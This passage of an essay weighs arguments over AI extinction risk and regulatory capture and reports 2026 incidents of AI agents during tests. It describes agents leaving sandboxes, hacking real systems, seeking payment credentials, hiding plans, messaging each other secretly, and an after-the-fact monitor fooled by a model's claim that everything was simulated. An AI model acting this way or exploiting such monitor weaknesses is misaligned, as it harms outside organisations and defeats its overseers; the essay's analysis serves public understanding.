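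The constraints are hard to write. Bengio describes a system with a main goal, *G*, and a safety specification, *S*, which can only approximate what people would find unacceptable. If the system can easily achieve *G* without violating any reading of *S*, there is no problem. If it cannot, it has to search for a plan that achieves *G* and still counts as satisfying *S*, and it is likely to find loopholes, as corporate lawyers do when they maximise profit within the letter of the law. The robot that locks the kitchen door has found a loophole in the rule against disabling people, and a more capable robot would find loopholes that its designers could not imagine.

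LeCun suggested in 2019 that AI could help set the objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. Bengio replied that such learned judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed while the generator trains against it, the generator ends up producing the same image repeatedly, because it has found one that the discriminator accepts. A system that trains against a learned constraint could exploit the constraint's weaknesses in the same way.

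A constraint can also fail because the system never acquired it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarises the worry that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI system a specific goal, and that there are theoretical reasons to expect training to instil a somewhat different one. Objective-driven AI avoids only part of this problem. An engineer can write "do not harm people" into the objective, but the machine must still learn from data what counts as a person and what counts as harm. Byrnes predicts that LeCun's design would produce machines that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for humanity. Nobody has built a highly capable objective-driven system, so neither his prediction nor LeCun's has been tested.

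LeCun's best answer is that imperfect objectives are nothing new. He argued that societies have governed people, companies and states with laws for thousands of years, and have changed the laws when they worked badly. He gave the example of Facebook, his employer at the time, which had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, when the side effects became clear. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, because Facebook corrected its objective, but only after the harm was visible, and users could not prevent that harm in the meantime.

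Bengio proposes to avoid the difficulty by building systems without goals. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, he said that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals might give it dangerous drives and desires, according to an article quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). He and LeCun both think that what a machine does depends on the objective people give it, but Bengio is much less confident that people can get the objective right.

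In his remark about brakes, LeCun assumes that only a fool would leave out a safety feature. Anthropic has described a case in which competent people did so. It trained two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5, one of them with exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released the other version, which did slightly worse on safety tests but which its employees found much more usable. The staff had only weak evidence that the exercises would help, and some evidence that they made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's later misbehaviour.

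### The incidents of 2026

Russell's robot was hypothetical, but in the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from these incidents.

The largest case was the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet and apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages to a hidden message board, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Some had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat, such as finding the answers on another company's server. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

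Anthropic published an assessment of four smaller cases in September. Each happened during a test of hacking skills in which a Claude model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it attacked real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers install code from, and 15 outside systems installed it.

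LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes (closed test environments), not the agents. He also told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. The remarks fit his view that present systems are not intelligent and therefore not dangerous. He expressed that view in an interview with the newspaper Handelsblatt, which Tech Europe covered in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*.

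The companies' own findings support much of this. Anthropic accepts that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it found that none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that this was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers replayed the run with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as LeCun would expect with a clearer constraint.

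At first Anthropic, too, thought that the incidents were mainly operational failures. In its initial report, on 30 July, it accepted the models' statements, in their reasoning, that everything around them was simulated. It changed its mind after experiments in which its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points mid-run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a readiness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

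A later experiment bears more directly on LeCun's claim that the agents did as people asked. Anthropic's researchers built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by breaking the limits they had been told to stay within. The models often did so. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, which weakens the result.

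A separate case is also hard to blame on a leak in the sandbox, because the testers had opened it on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers could have kept the internet off, and the institute now does so in such tests.

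None of this shows that the models wanted power. In its four cases Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal what the models had done. Those findings count in LeCun's favour. But Russell's robot has no goal beyond coffee either, and his argument is about the means it adopts. During an exercise in retrieving data, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account, which required a phone number, which required payment, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. Nobody had built in a desire for money, and the model had no use for it except as a step towards finishing the exercise.

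The OpenAI agents are harder to classify. They tried to keep their plans secret, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports, and they gained access to systems that OpenAI had not opened to them. But they also pressed one another to accept what they called "permadeath" for the good of the group, even if it meant failing at their own tasks. One tried to delay, then apparently gave in and ran an experiment that would end in its own failure, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This fits LeCun's claim that machines have no survival instinct. It also fits instrumental convergence, which treats survival only as a means, so an agent that works for a group can give up its own survival if the group carries on.

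In 2019 LeCun told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that a trained system could not spontaneously depart from its original behaviour. That was a reasonable description then, but the incidents show that it does not fit agents that work for hours and devise unintended ways around obstacles. The incidents also show that a system can use unwanted means even when nobody has built any ambition into it.

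These cases cannot show what a superintelligent system would do, since the agents were far weaker and people regained control of them. They also do not test objective-driven AI, because the agents ran on language models, which LeCun has long said lack proper constraints. His explanation and Anthropic's could both be true. Engineers should fix a faulty sandbox, but fixing it does not change how an agent behaves if it gets out. LeCun's explanation is reassuring only if engineers can build sandboxes that contain systems that are rapidly getting better at hacking.

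### Correction and checkpoints

LeCun does not expect the first designs to be perfect. He wrote in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that engineers fixed these problems. This approach can work for AI only if people survive each failure, notice it, and understand it well enough to prevent the next one.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence that alignment can improve by trial and error, although LeCun's opponents sometimes write as if it could not. Anthropic took a copy of Claude Mythos 5 from midway through its training and finished training it with more exercises in respecting limits. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. The newer models also misbehave less often in Anthropic's tests.

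Noticing the failures was harder. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's agents hacked through several systems for two months before anybody realised what they were doing. When the agents used an internal service so heavily that it broke down, staff investigated and locked it down but did not grasp the full scale of what they had found, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this serious, and its first search of its records missed an incident from January. The companies did not catch the agents in time, but they had a chance to learn because the damage was limited.

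Other sceptics rely on a related idea, which Swoboda and colleagues call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. In their reconstruction, a superintelligent system could threaten humanity only after people had built it, handed over the resources it needs, automated the whole economy, given it access to weapons of mass destruction, and lost the ability to shut it down. People can step in at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

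The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three other researchers argued in 2023 that a superintelligent system would depend on people for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to preserve humanity until machines could run the entire economy. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI system tried to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he thought AI did pose an existential risk, chiefly through misuse.

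Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once superintelligence exists. By definition, such a system plans and persuades better than people do. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into facilities, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They consider the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the open letter of March 2023 requested.

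Their objection to the later checkpoints depends heavily on how capable they assume the system is. LeCun expects gradual progress, in which case people will deal with many dangerous but beatable systems before they face one that can outwit everybody. The Hugging Face attack was one such checkpoint, and it exposed a weakness in the argument that exists even without superintelligence. OpenAI never decided to give its agents internet access or a means of communication, but the agents found both themselves. People cannot step in at a checkpoint they don't know they have reached.

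Even a warning that people notice may come late. Three researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that she was not sure there would be another warning shot before it was too late, Mother Jones reports. "More than halfway" is her impression, not a measurement. Still, Bengio had made the general point two years earlier that legislators keep patching the law as companies find loopholes in it, but it is not clear that people would get many chances to patch the loopholes found by a superintelligent system.

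### Defenders' AI against attackers' AI

If correction fails, LeCun's last resort is a second machine built only to neutralise the rogue one. He wrote in 2019 that the second machine would "win every time", provided the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared such machines to a police force with authority over AI systems but not over people.

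A specialised program can beat a general one at a fixed game such as chess, but in a conflict the attacker chooses how to attack. Bengio gives the example of a biological weapon, which a rogue system could develop in secret and release all at once, leaving the defender to look for a cure while people died. Human armies have seldom used such weapons, mainly because the disease might spread to their own side, but that risk would not deter a machine trying to eliminate humanity.

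The defending AI systems would also have to be trustworthy. Byrnes points out that good people cannot use powerful, well-behaved AI to stop bad AI if nobody knows how to make powerful AI behave well. LeCun can reply that a defender does not need general intelligence, so it might be easier to control than the system it guards against. That is a fair point about a program that scans for computer viruses, but it is less convincing for one that has to anticipate everything a superintelligent opponent might try.

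Companies already use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Anthropic tested how well this works by replaying its incidents to see what its monitors would have caught. The filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and new monitors that can stop a run in progress also caught such behaviour reliably. But another monitor, which reads records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. The model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

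METR's investigators ran into the same weakness. They had too many messages to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to analyze them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and was "very credulous".

Defensive AI can therefore be useful, but it does not always work. Anthropic found the monitor's fault by replaying an attack that had already happened, and in September it was still working on a remedy. LeCun's gradual method suits faults like this, which people can study afterward, but defenders would have to stop an engineered virus without having practiced.

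## Andrew Ng's charge that extinction talk invites regulatory capture

Andrew Ng sees no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction, but his best-known reply to the warnings is that some large technology companies benefit from them. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that these companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of extinction. Business Insider also quoted him calling that fear "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would greatly damage the open-source community. He feared regulatory capture, in which an industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules for its own benefit.

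In this dispute, "open source" mostly means open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Meta published its Llama models this way, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their best models private and sold access to them. Companies that sell access lose customers when a free model is nearly as good as theirs.

### What Ng claimed

Ng made several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Some companies almost certainly dislike competing with free products. In a memo that leaked from Google in 2023, the writer warned that open-source models were faster, more private and, for their size, more capable, according to DailyAI. It is much harder to establish whether companies spread fear of extinction for that reason, because outsiders cannot see their motives. Their lobbyists' requests are easier to trace. Ng said they wanted licensing,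 under which a company would need a government's permission to build or release a large AI model.

Ng thought licensing AI would crush innovation without making AI safer. He saw it as combining two bad ideas, that AI could make people extinct and that burdensome licences were a good protection, and called the result a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

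According to several headlines, including the Australian Financial Review's own, Ng accused "Big Tech" of lying. The Review's headline is reported in Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023). Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) had a milder headline but kept "lying" in the summary underneath. The word does not appear in the remarks these outlets quoted, and Ng had spoken of only some large companies. In his newsletter letter that week, The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he wrote that he did not doubt the sincerity of many people who feared extinction, and he attributed the push for licences to "some lobbyists for large companies".

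Ng supported some regulation. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, which he sent in December 2023 to a forum on the risks of AI, he asked for rules on applications of AI, such as medical devices, self-driving cars and software that decides who gets a loan. He wanted the rules to become stricter as a product reached more people, so that a chatbot with 100 million users would face more rules than a research project with 100. He also wanted large platforms to give regulators and researchers access to information, and government agencies to have the money to estimate the risk of catastrophes.

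Ng opposed regulating the underlying technology, especially by the amount of computation used to train a model. He compared this to regulating electric motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a small one, but either could run the equipment in a bioweapons laboratory, so he argued that it makes sense to regulate the weapons, not the motors.

Unlike a motor, which does nothing until somebody builds it into a machine, a capable AI agent can do harm before anyone turns it into a product. Ng's statement describes a model still being tested in a company's data centre as technology, not an application. OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so rules for applications alone would not have covered them.

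### How a licence can protect large companies

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that established firms often want strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out. A licence can do this even if every company pays the same for it. Suppose that testing, audits and lawyers cost each licensed developer $10 million a year, and that both companies below earn a profit of 20% of revenue before those costs. All figures are illustrative.

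| Per year (illustrative) | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the licence | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Cost of the licence | $10 million | $10 million |
| Profit after the licence | $1.99 billion | Loss of $6 million |

The large developer can easily afford the cost, while the small one has to close or find new investors. If ten such rivals closed and the large developer took half their business, it would gain $100 million in revenue and about $20 million in profit. After licensing costs, it would be $10 million better off than before the licence existed.

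Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. If the rule applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, the small company in the example pays nothing, and the licence adds at most a tenth to the training cost of the models it covers. Elon Musk made a similar point when he replied to Ng that the risk came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage".

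An exemption gives less protection to open-weight models, because many small companies build on a large model that someone else has published. The publisher would need the licence, and it cannot switch off copies that other people are running. It might stop publishing models if the law held it responsible for how others used them. Ng's fear for open source is therefore more plausible than his fear for small developers in general, though it depends on how a law treats published models.

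Ng also thinks open models are safer, an idea Hinton mocked by proposing to "open source nuclear weapons too". Ng points out that programmers find and repair faults quickly in open-source software because anyone can inspect it. But ordinary source code is written for people to read, whereas a model's parameters are billions of numbers that reveal little when inspected. Publishing them lets outside researchers run experiments that a company might not allow, but it also lets malicious users remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model afterwards.

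Strict rules that favour large firms are not always capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as an outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence. Drug trials also cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, and few people would abolish them for that reason. If AI could kill everyone and licensing would greatly reduce that risk, the public might do well to accept less competition. Ng's charge therefore depends on his belief that the risk is tiny.

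### Ng's estimate of the risk

In his Senate statement, Ng supported that belief with a calculation that he offered as an illustration, not a definitive answer. He imagined a leading AI system adopting a goal that involves the end of humanity, perhaps because somebody has asked it to cut carbon emissions, and put the chance of this at less than 0.1% over the next hundred years. He gave a chance of less than 1% that other leading AI systems would fail to detect and help stop the rogue one, and another 1% that it would gain the means to kill everyone. Multiplying the three gives one in ten million.

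The method is useful because it shows exactly where a reader might disagree. Someone who put the same steps at 10%, 50% and 10% would get one in 200, which is 50,000 times Ng's estimate. Those numbers have no better basis than his, and he acknowledged that his own assumptions were debatable.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. A system capable of planning the end of humanity would probably also be good at hiding its plans, so other systems should be much more likely to miss them than to miss an ordinary fault. Ng's confidence in detection also looks optimistic after the events of 2026, when nobody realised for two months what OpenAI's agents were doing.

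Ng gave a low figure for the first step partly because, he said, advanced AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. But a system can know that and still act otherwise, as Claude Fable 5 did when it fixed prices in a simulated business test. Ng treated deliberate misuse separately. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think that making a bioweapon would stay hard even with AI's help, because of the laboratory work. He expected an early warning, since drug companies would be producing many cheap new cures before a poorly funded terrorist could produce a new disease. He may be right about the order of events, but that doesn't establish how much time the warning would give.

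### The exchange of autumn 2023

LeCun had made a similar accusation just before Ng's interview appeared, and had named the people he was accusing. On 29 October, three days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the physicist Max Tegmark thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for taking existential risk seriously. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a pause. He told LeCun that the arguments of Hinton, Bengio and others could not be refuted with "snark and corporate lobbying alone".

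LeCun replied that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. He predicted that if the campaign succeeded, a few companies would control AI and therefore everything people read and see online. According to DailyAI, Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this and that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture.

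Hinton replied on X two days later. He wrote that Ng was calling the risk of extinction "a big-tech conspiracy", but that this did not fit the fact that he himself had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risk. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), LeCun responded that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

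Hinton's departure is good evidence that he was not working for Google's benefit, but LeCun's accusation could be true even if Hinton was sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same law, using bans on Sunday alcohol sales as his example. Baptists supported the bans from conviction, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to close for a day. LeCun in effect put Hinton and Bengio among the Baptists. But both kinds of people can support a warning whether it is true or false, so his point is a reason to examine proposed laws closely, not to doubt the danger.

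LeCun was less consistent about the executives. He posted that at least one large company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". Then he said that he had not used the word "lying", and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong. VentureBeat printed both remarks. LeCun thought these leaders had a superiority complex that made them believe they could be trusted with AI but the public could not.

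Bengio replied on 2 November that LeCun did not know the danger was unreal, because "nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to dismiss it without strong evidence. But he accepted part of the complaint. He wanted governments to hear independent voices as well as technology companies when they wrote rules, and he called the concentration of power the "number two problem" after existential risk, as Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) reported. Bengio and LeCun both fear that a few companies will control AI, but they disagree about whether there is a worse danger.

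### The critics' own interests

A year later, in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch at Halloween 2024, Ng listed what people can gain by frightening others, including attention, investment and burdens on their competitors. But he conceded that any particular person's motives were hard to guess, and wrote that arguments about the substance should carry the most weight. He tries to judge a policy by what it would do, for example whether it would stifle open source.

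Ng's list fits chief executives better than academics, but it partly fits academics too. He told the Senate that non-profits could raise money "to fight the phantoms they conjured". Bengio now runs LawZero, a non-profit that depends partly on government money, so he has an institution to maintain. But he founded it two years after he began to warn of extinction, so it cannot explain why he started.

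The critics have financial interests too. LeCun worked for Meta when he praised it for publishing its models, and strict rules on open models would have hurt the company. He has since founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Ng's AI Fund invests in AI companies, including Kira Learning. His evidence that talk of extinction was frightening teenagers away from the field came from students on courses that Kira Learning designed.

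Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of companies and executives who accuse others of regulatory capture when the accusation seems to serve their own interests, citing LeCun, Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen as examples. This does not refute LeCun or Ng, just as Altman's interests do not refute the extinction warnings. Public statements from either side are weaker evidence than what companies tried to get from lawmakers.

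### What companies asked lawmakers for

Ng could point to Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman said that "regulatory intervention by governments" was crucial to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models, according to 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder Tech Giants Are Lying About Danger of AI*. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable systems. He also said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects, but he headed a leading developer and was asking for licences while warning of grave danger, much as Ng described.

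In private, companies seem to have wanted weaker rules. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including current and former congressional staff, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most feared that industry would use its influence to get weak regulation or none. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One, an economist, said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. The other said that developers were not yet trying to shut out competitors because their products were not commercially successful, a reason that no longer holds.

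Wei and colleagues also noted, citing press reports, that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. Companies also fought such rules in the European Union's AI Act. One was Mistral, a French developer that publishes open-weight models. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former government official, lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company.

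These interviews record what a small group of informed people believed, and few of them could have seen much of the lobbying firsthand. Still, they make Ng's own proposal look less neutral. Several interviewees said that companies were pushing for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. Ng recommended the same approach to the Senate. One interviewee said industry could capture the rules by shifting legal duties from the developers of such models to the businesses that use them. Ng may be right about where to regulate, but by his own standard, his proposal deserves careful scrutiny because large companies would benefit from it.

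The 2024 fight over California's bill SB 1047 tested his theory in practice. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computation. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers if they neglected these duties and a catastrophe followed, but they would not have needed a licence. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Ng and LeCun opposed it.

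If large developers with private models wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, one would expect them to have supported SB 1047. But OpenAI and Google opposed it, as did Meta, which had open models to protect. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out large models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was close to Ng's point about motors.

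OpenAI tried to stop a California law that targeted catastrophic risk and exempted small developers. It said it preferred federal rules, so its opposition does not prove that it would have rejected a national licence. Even so, Ng's account fits Altman's testimony much better than it fits OpenAI's conduct in California.

Anthropic fits Ng's account best, since it has supported several laws. In September 2025 it backed SB 53, a milder California bill that required large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the rules covered only companies with highly capable models, to spare smaller ones. That makes the law a poor way to keep out start-ups, but it could still help Anthropic against other large developers. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies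 may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to bear the same cost.

LeCun renewed his accusation two months later, after Anthropic described a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. A US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun said that companies such as Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had made a similar charge. Amodei has called equating regulation with capture an "overly simplified picture of the world", and he thinks many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

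### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In June 2026, Amodei asked for something close to what Ng had feared. He proposed that qualified outsiders test the most advanced models and that a government agency be able to block any that posed an unacceptable risk. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects new types of aircraft before they fly.

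On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Amodei published another essay urging companies and governments to "pace the frontier". He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and report on its safety practices. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do so too, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Amodei also wanted the leading laboratories to cooperate voluntarily, with a legal waiver from the government, until the United States passed a law.

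That waiver deserves scrutiny from anyone worried about regulatory capture, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A pact among the leading developers could preserve their lead if it also bound everyone behind them, but if it bound only the leaders, it would give developers of open-weight models time to catch up.

Less than three weeks later, LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" in an interview with Fortune (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He said he worried more about regulatory capture than about extinction. He also called telling people that AI might kill them the worst marketing campaign imaginable (De Agostini, 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*). These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because a deluded person believes his own warnings, and warnings that ruin an industry's reputation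 are a poor way to win favourable rules. LeCun could reply, as he did about Hinton, that Amodei might be sincere and still help large companies control the market.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which made its motives look worse. Ng had written in 2024 that some entrepreneurs used the supposed dangers of their technology to excite investors, since anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Share price movements in September were little evidence for that idea. On the first trading day after Amodei's essay, an index of chipmakers fell 5.1% and the Japanese investor SoftBank fell by as much as 13.2%, according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale until 2027.

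Anthropic itself had no traded shares to fall, but its bankers might have had to accept a lower IPO price or a delay, as Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* explained. One possible benefit was legal, since John Coffee, who teaches securities law at Columbia, said that a company that has properly disclosed its risks is less exposed to fraud claims if disaster strikes. That protection gives a company a reason to describe the dangers in a legal filing, but not to call publicly for the whole industry to slow down.

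In a hostile column, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) reports that the sale went ahead and valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion. He calls the sale the culmination of a campaign to rig the industry's rules. The high price shows that the warnings did not ruin the company, but they may not have raised its value, because investors also had its fast-growing revenue to consider.

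Other people in the industry took positions that Ng's account does not easily explain. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had asked the US government in July for a way to slow AI down if necessary, though many of them presumably had pay or shares that depended on rapid growth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the industry to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Large companies have interests on both sides, and Huang's interest in selling more chips is at least as clear as Amodei's interest in strict rules.

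### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test their most advanced models and have independent evaluators examine them. The evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, and the developers could pay them. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

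This was milder than the inspection system Amodei had proposed in June. It required no licence, and it prohibited every other federal department and agency from suspending a model. It would also have overridden some state laws, including some in California, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

Safety advocates were angry that the bill required so little. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that Anthropic feared a government enforcing rules against it more than a government unable to enforce them against anyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had offered. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of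 Representatives, especially in its powers to make new rules and to shut down models in an emergency.

Bullock also gave a reason for those gaps unrelated to profit, which was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency powers. Anthropic had cause to worry about that, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

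Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, said that Anthropic's draft bill left out some of what the company wanted. He said that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to have been put into legal language, and that Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to leave states a larger role. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it will settle for.

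The draft is the clearest evidence so far of what a company that warns of catastrophe asks for in private, and it supports only part of Ng's charge. Anthropic did try to shape the law that would govern it, and some of the draft's terms suited it. But Ng had predicted that such companies would seek burdensome licences to keep out open-source competitors, whereas Anthropic's critics accused it of asking for too little regulation of the largest developers, including itself.

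## The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms

AI ethics researchers made the distraction argument as soon as the extinction warnings began. They argued that a warning can do damage by taking up time and money that people need for something else, even if nobody profits from the warning.

### The reply to the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four rejected the letter on 31 March in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, is a different researcher from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.

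DAIR's statement (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people identify synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. It said the letter ignored three harms: companies' exploitation of workers and massive taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The complaint went slightly too far, since the letter did warn of propaganda.

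They wanted people already affected by AI to have a say in the rules. Their examples included immigrants who face automated surveillance at borders, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI models. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for their products' output.

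Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Margaret Mitchell said ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The four also argued that people who imagine a mind inside a chatbot will hold the machine responsible instead of the company that built it. Part of Gebru's research is about the poorly paid workers AI companies depend on, many of them in poorer countries. She told TIME that the image of a sentient machine with no humans involved helps to hide these workers. In September 2026, Melanie Mitchell similarly objected to stories that described OpenAI's hacking agents as rogue agents escaping from their cages. She blamed the people who had failed to build safe tests.

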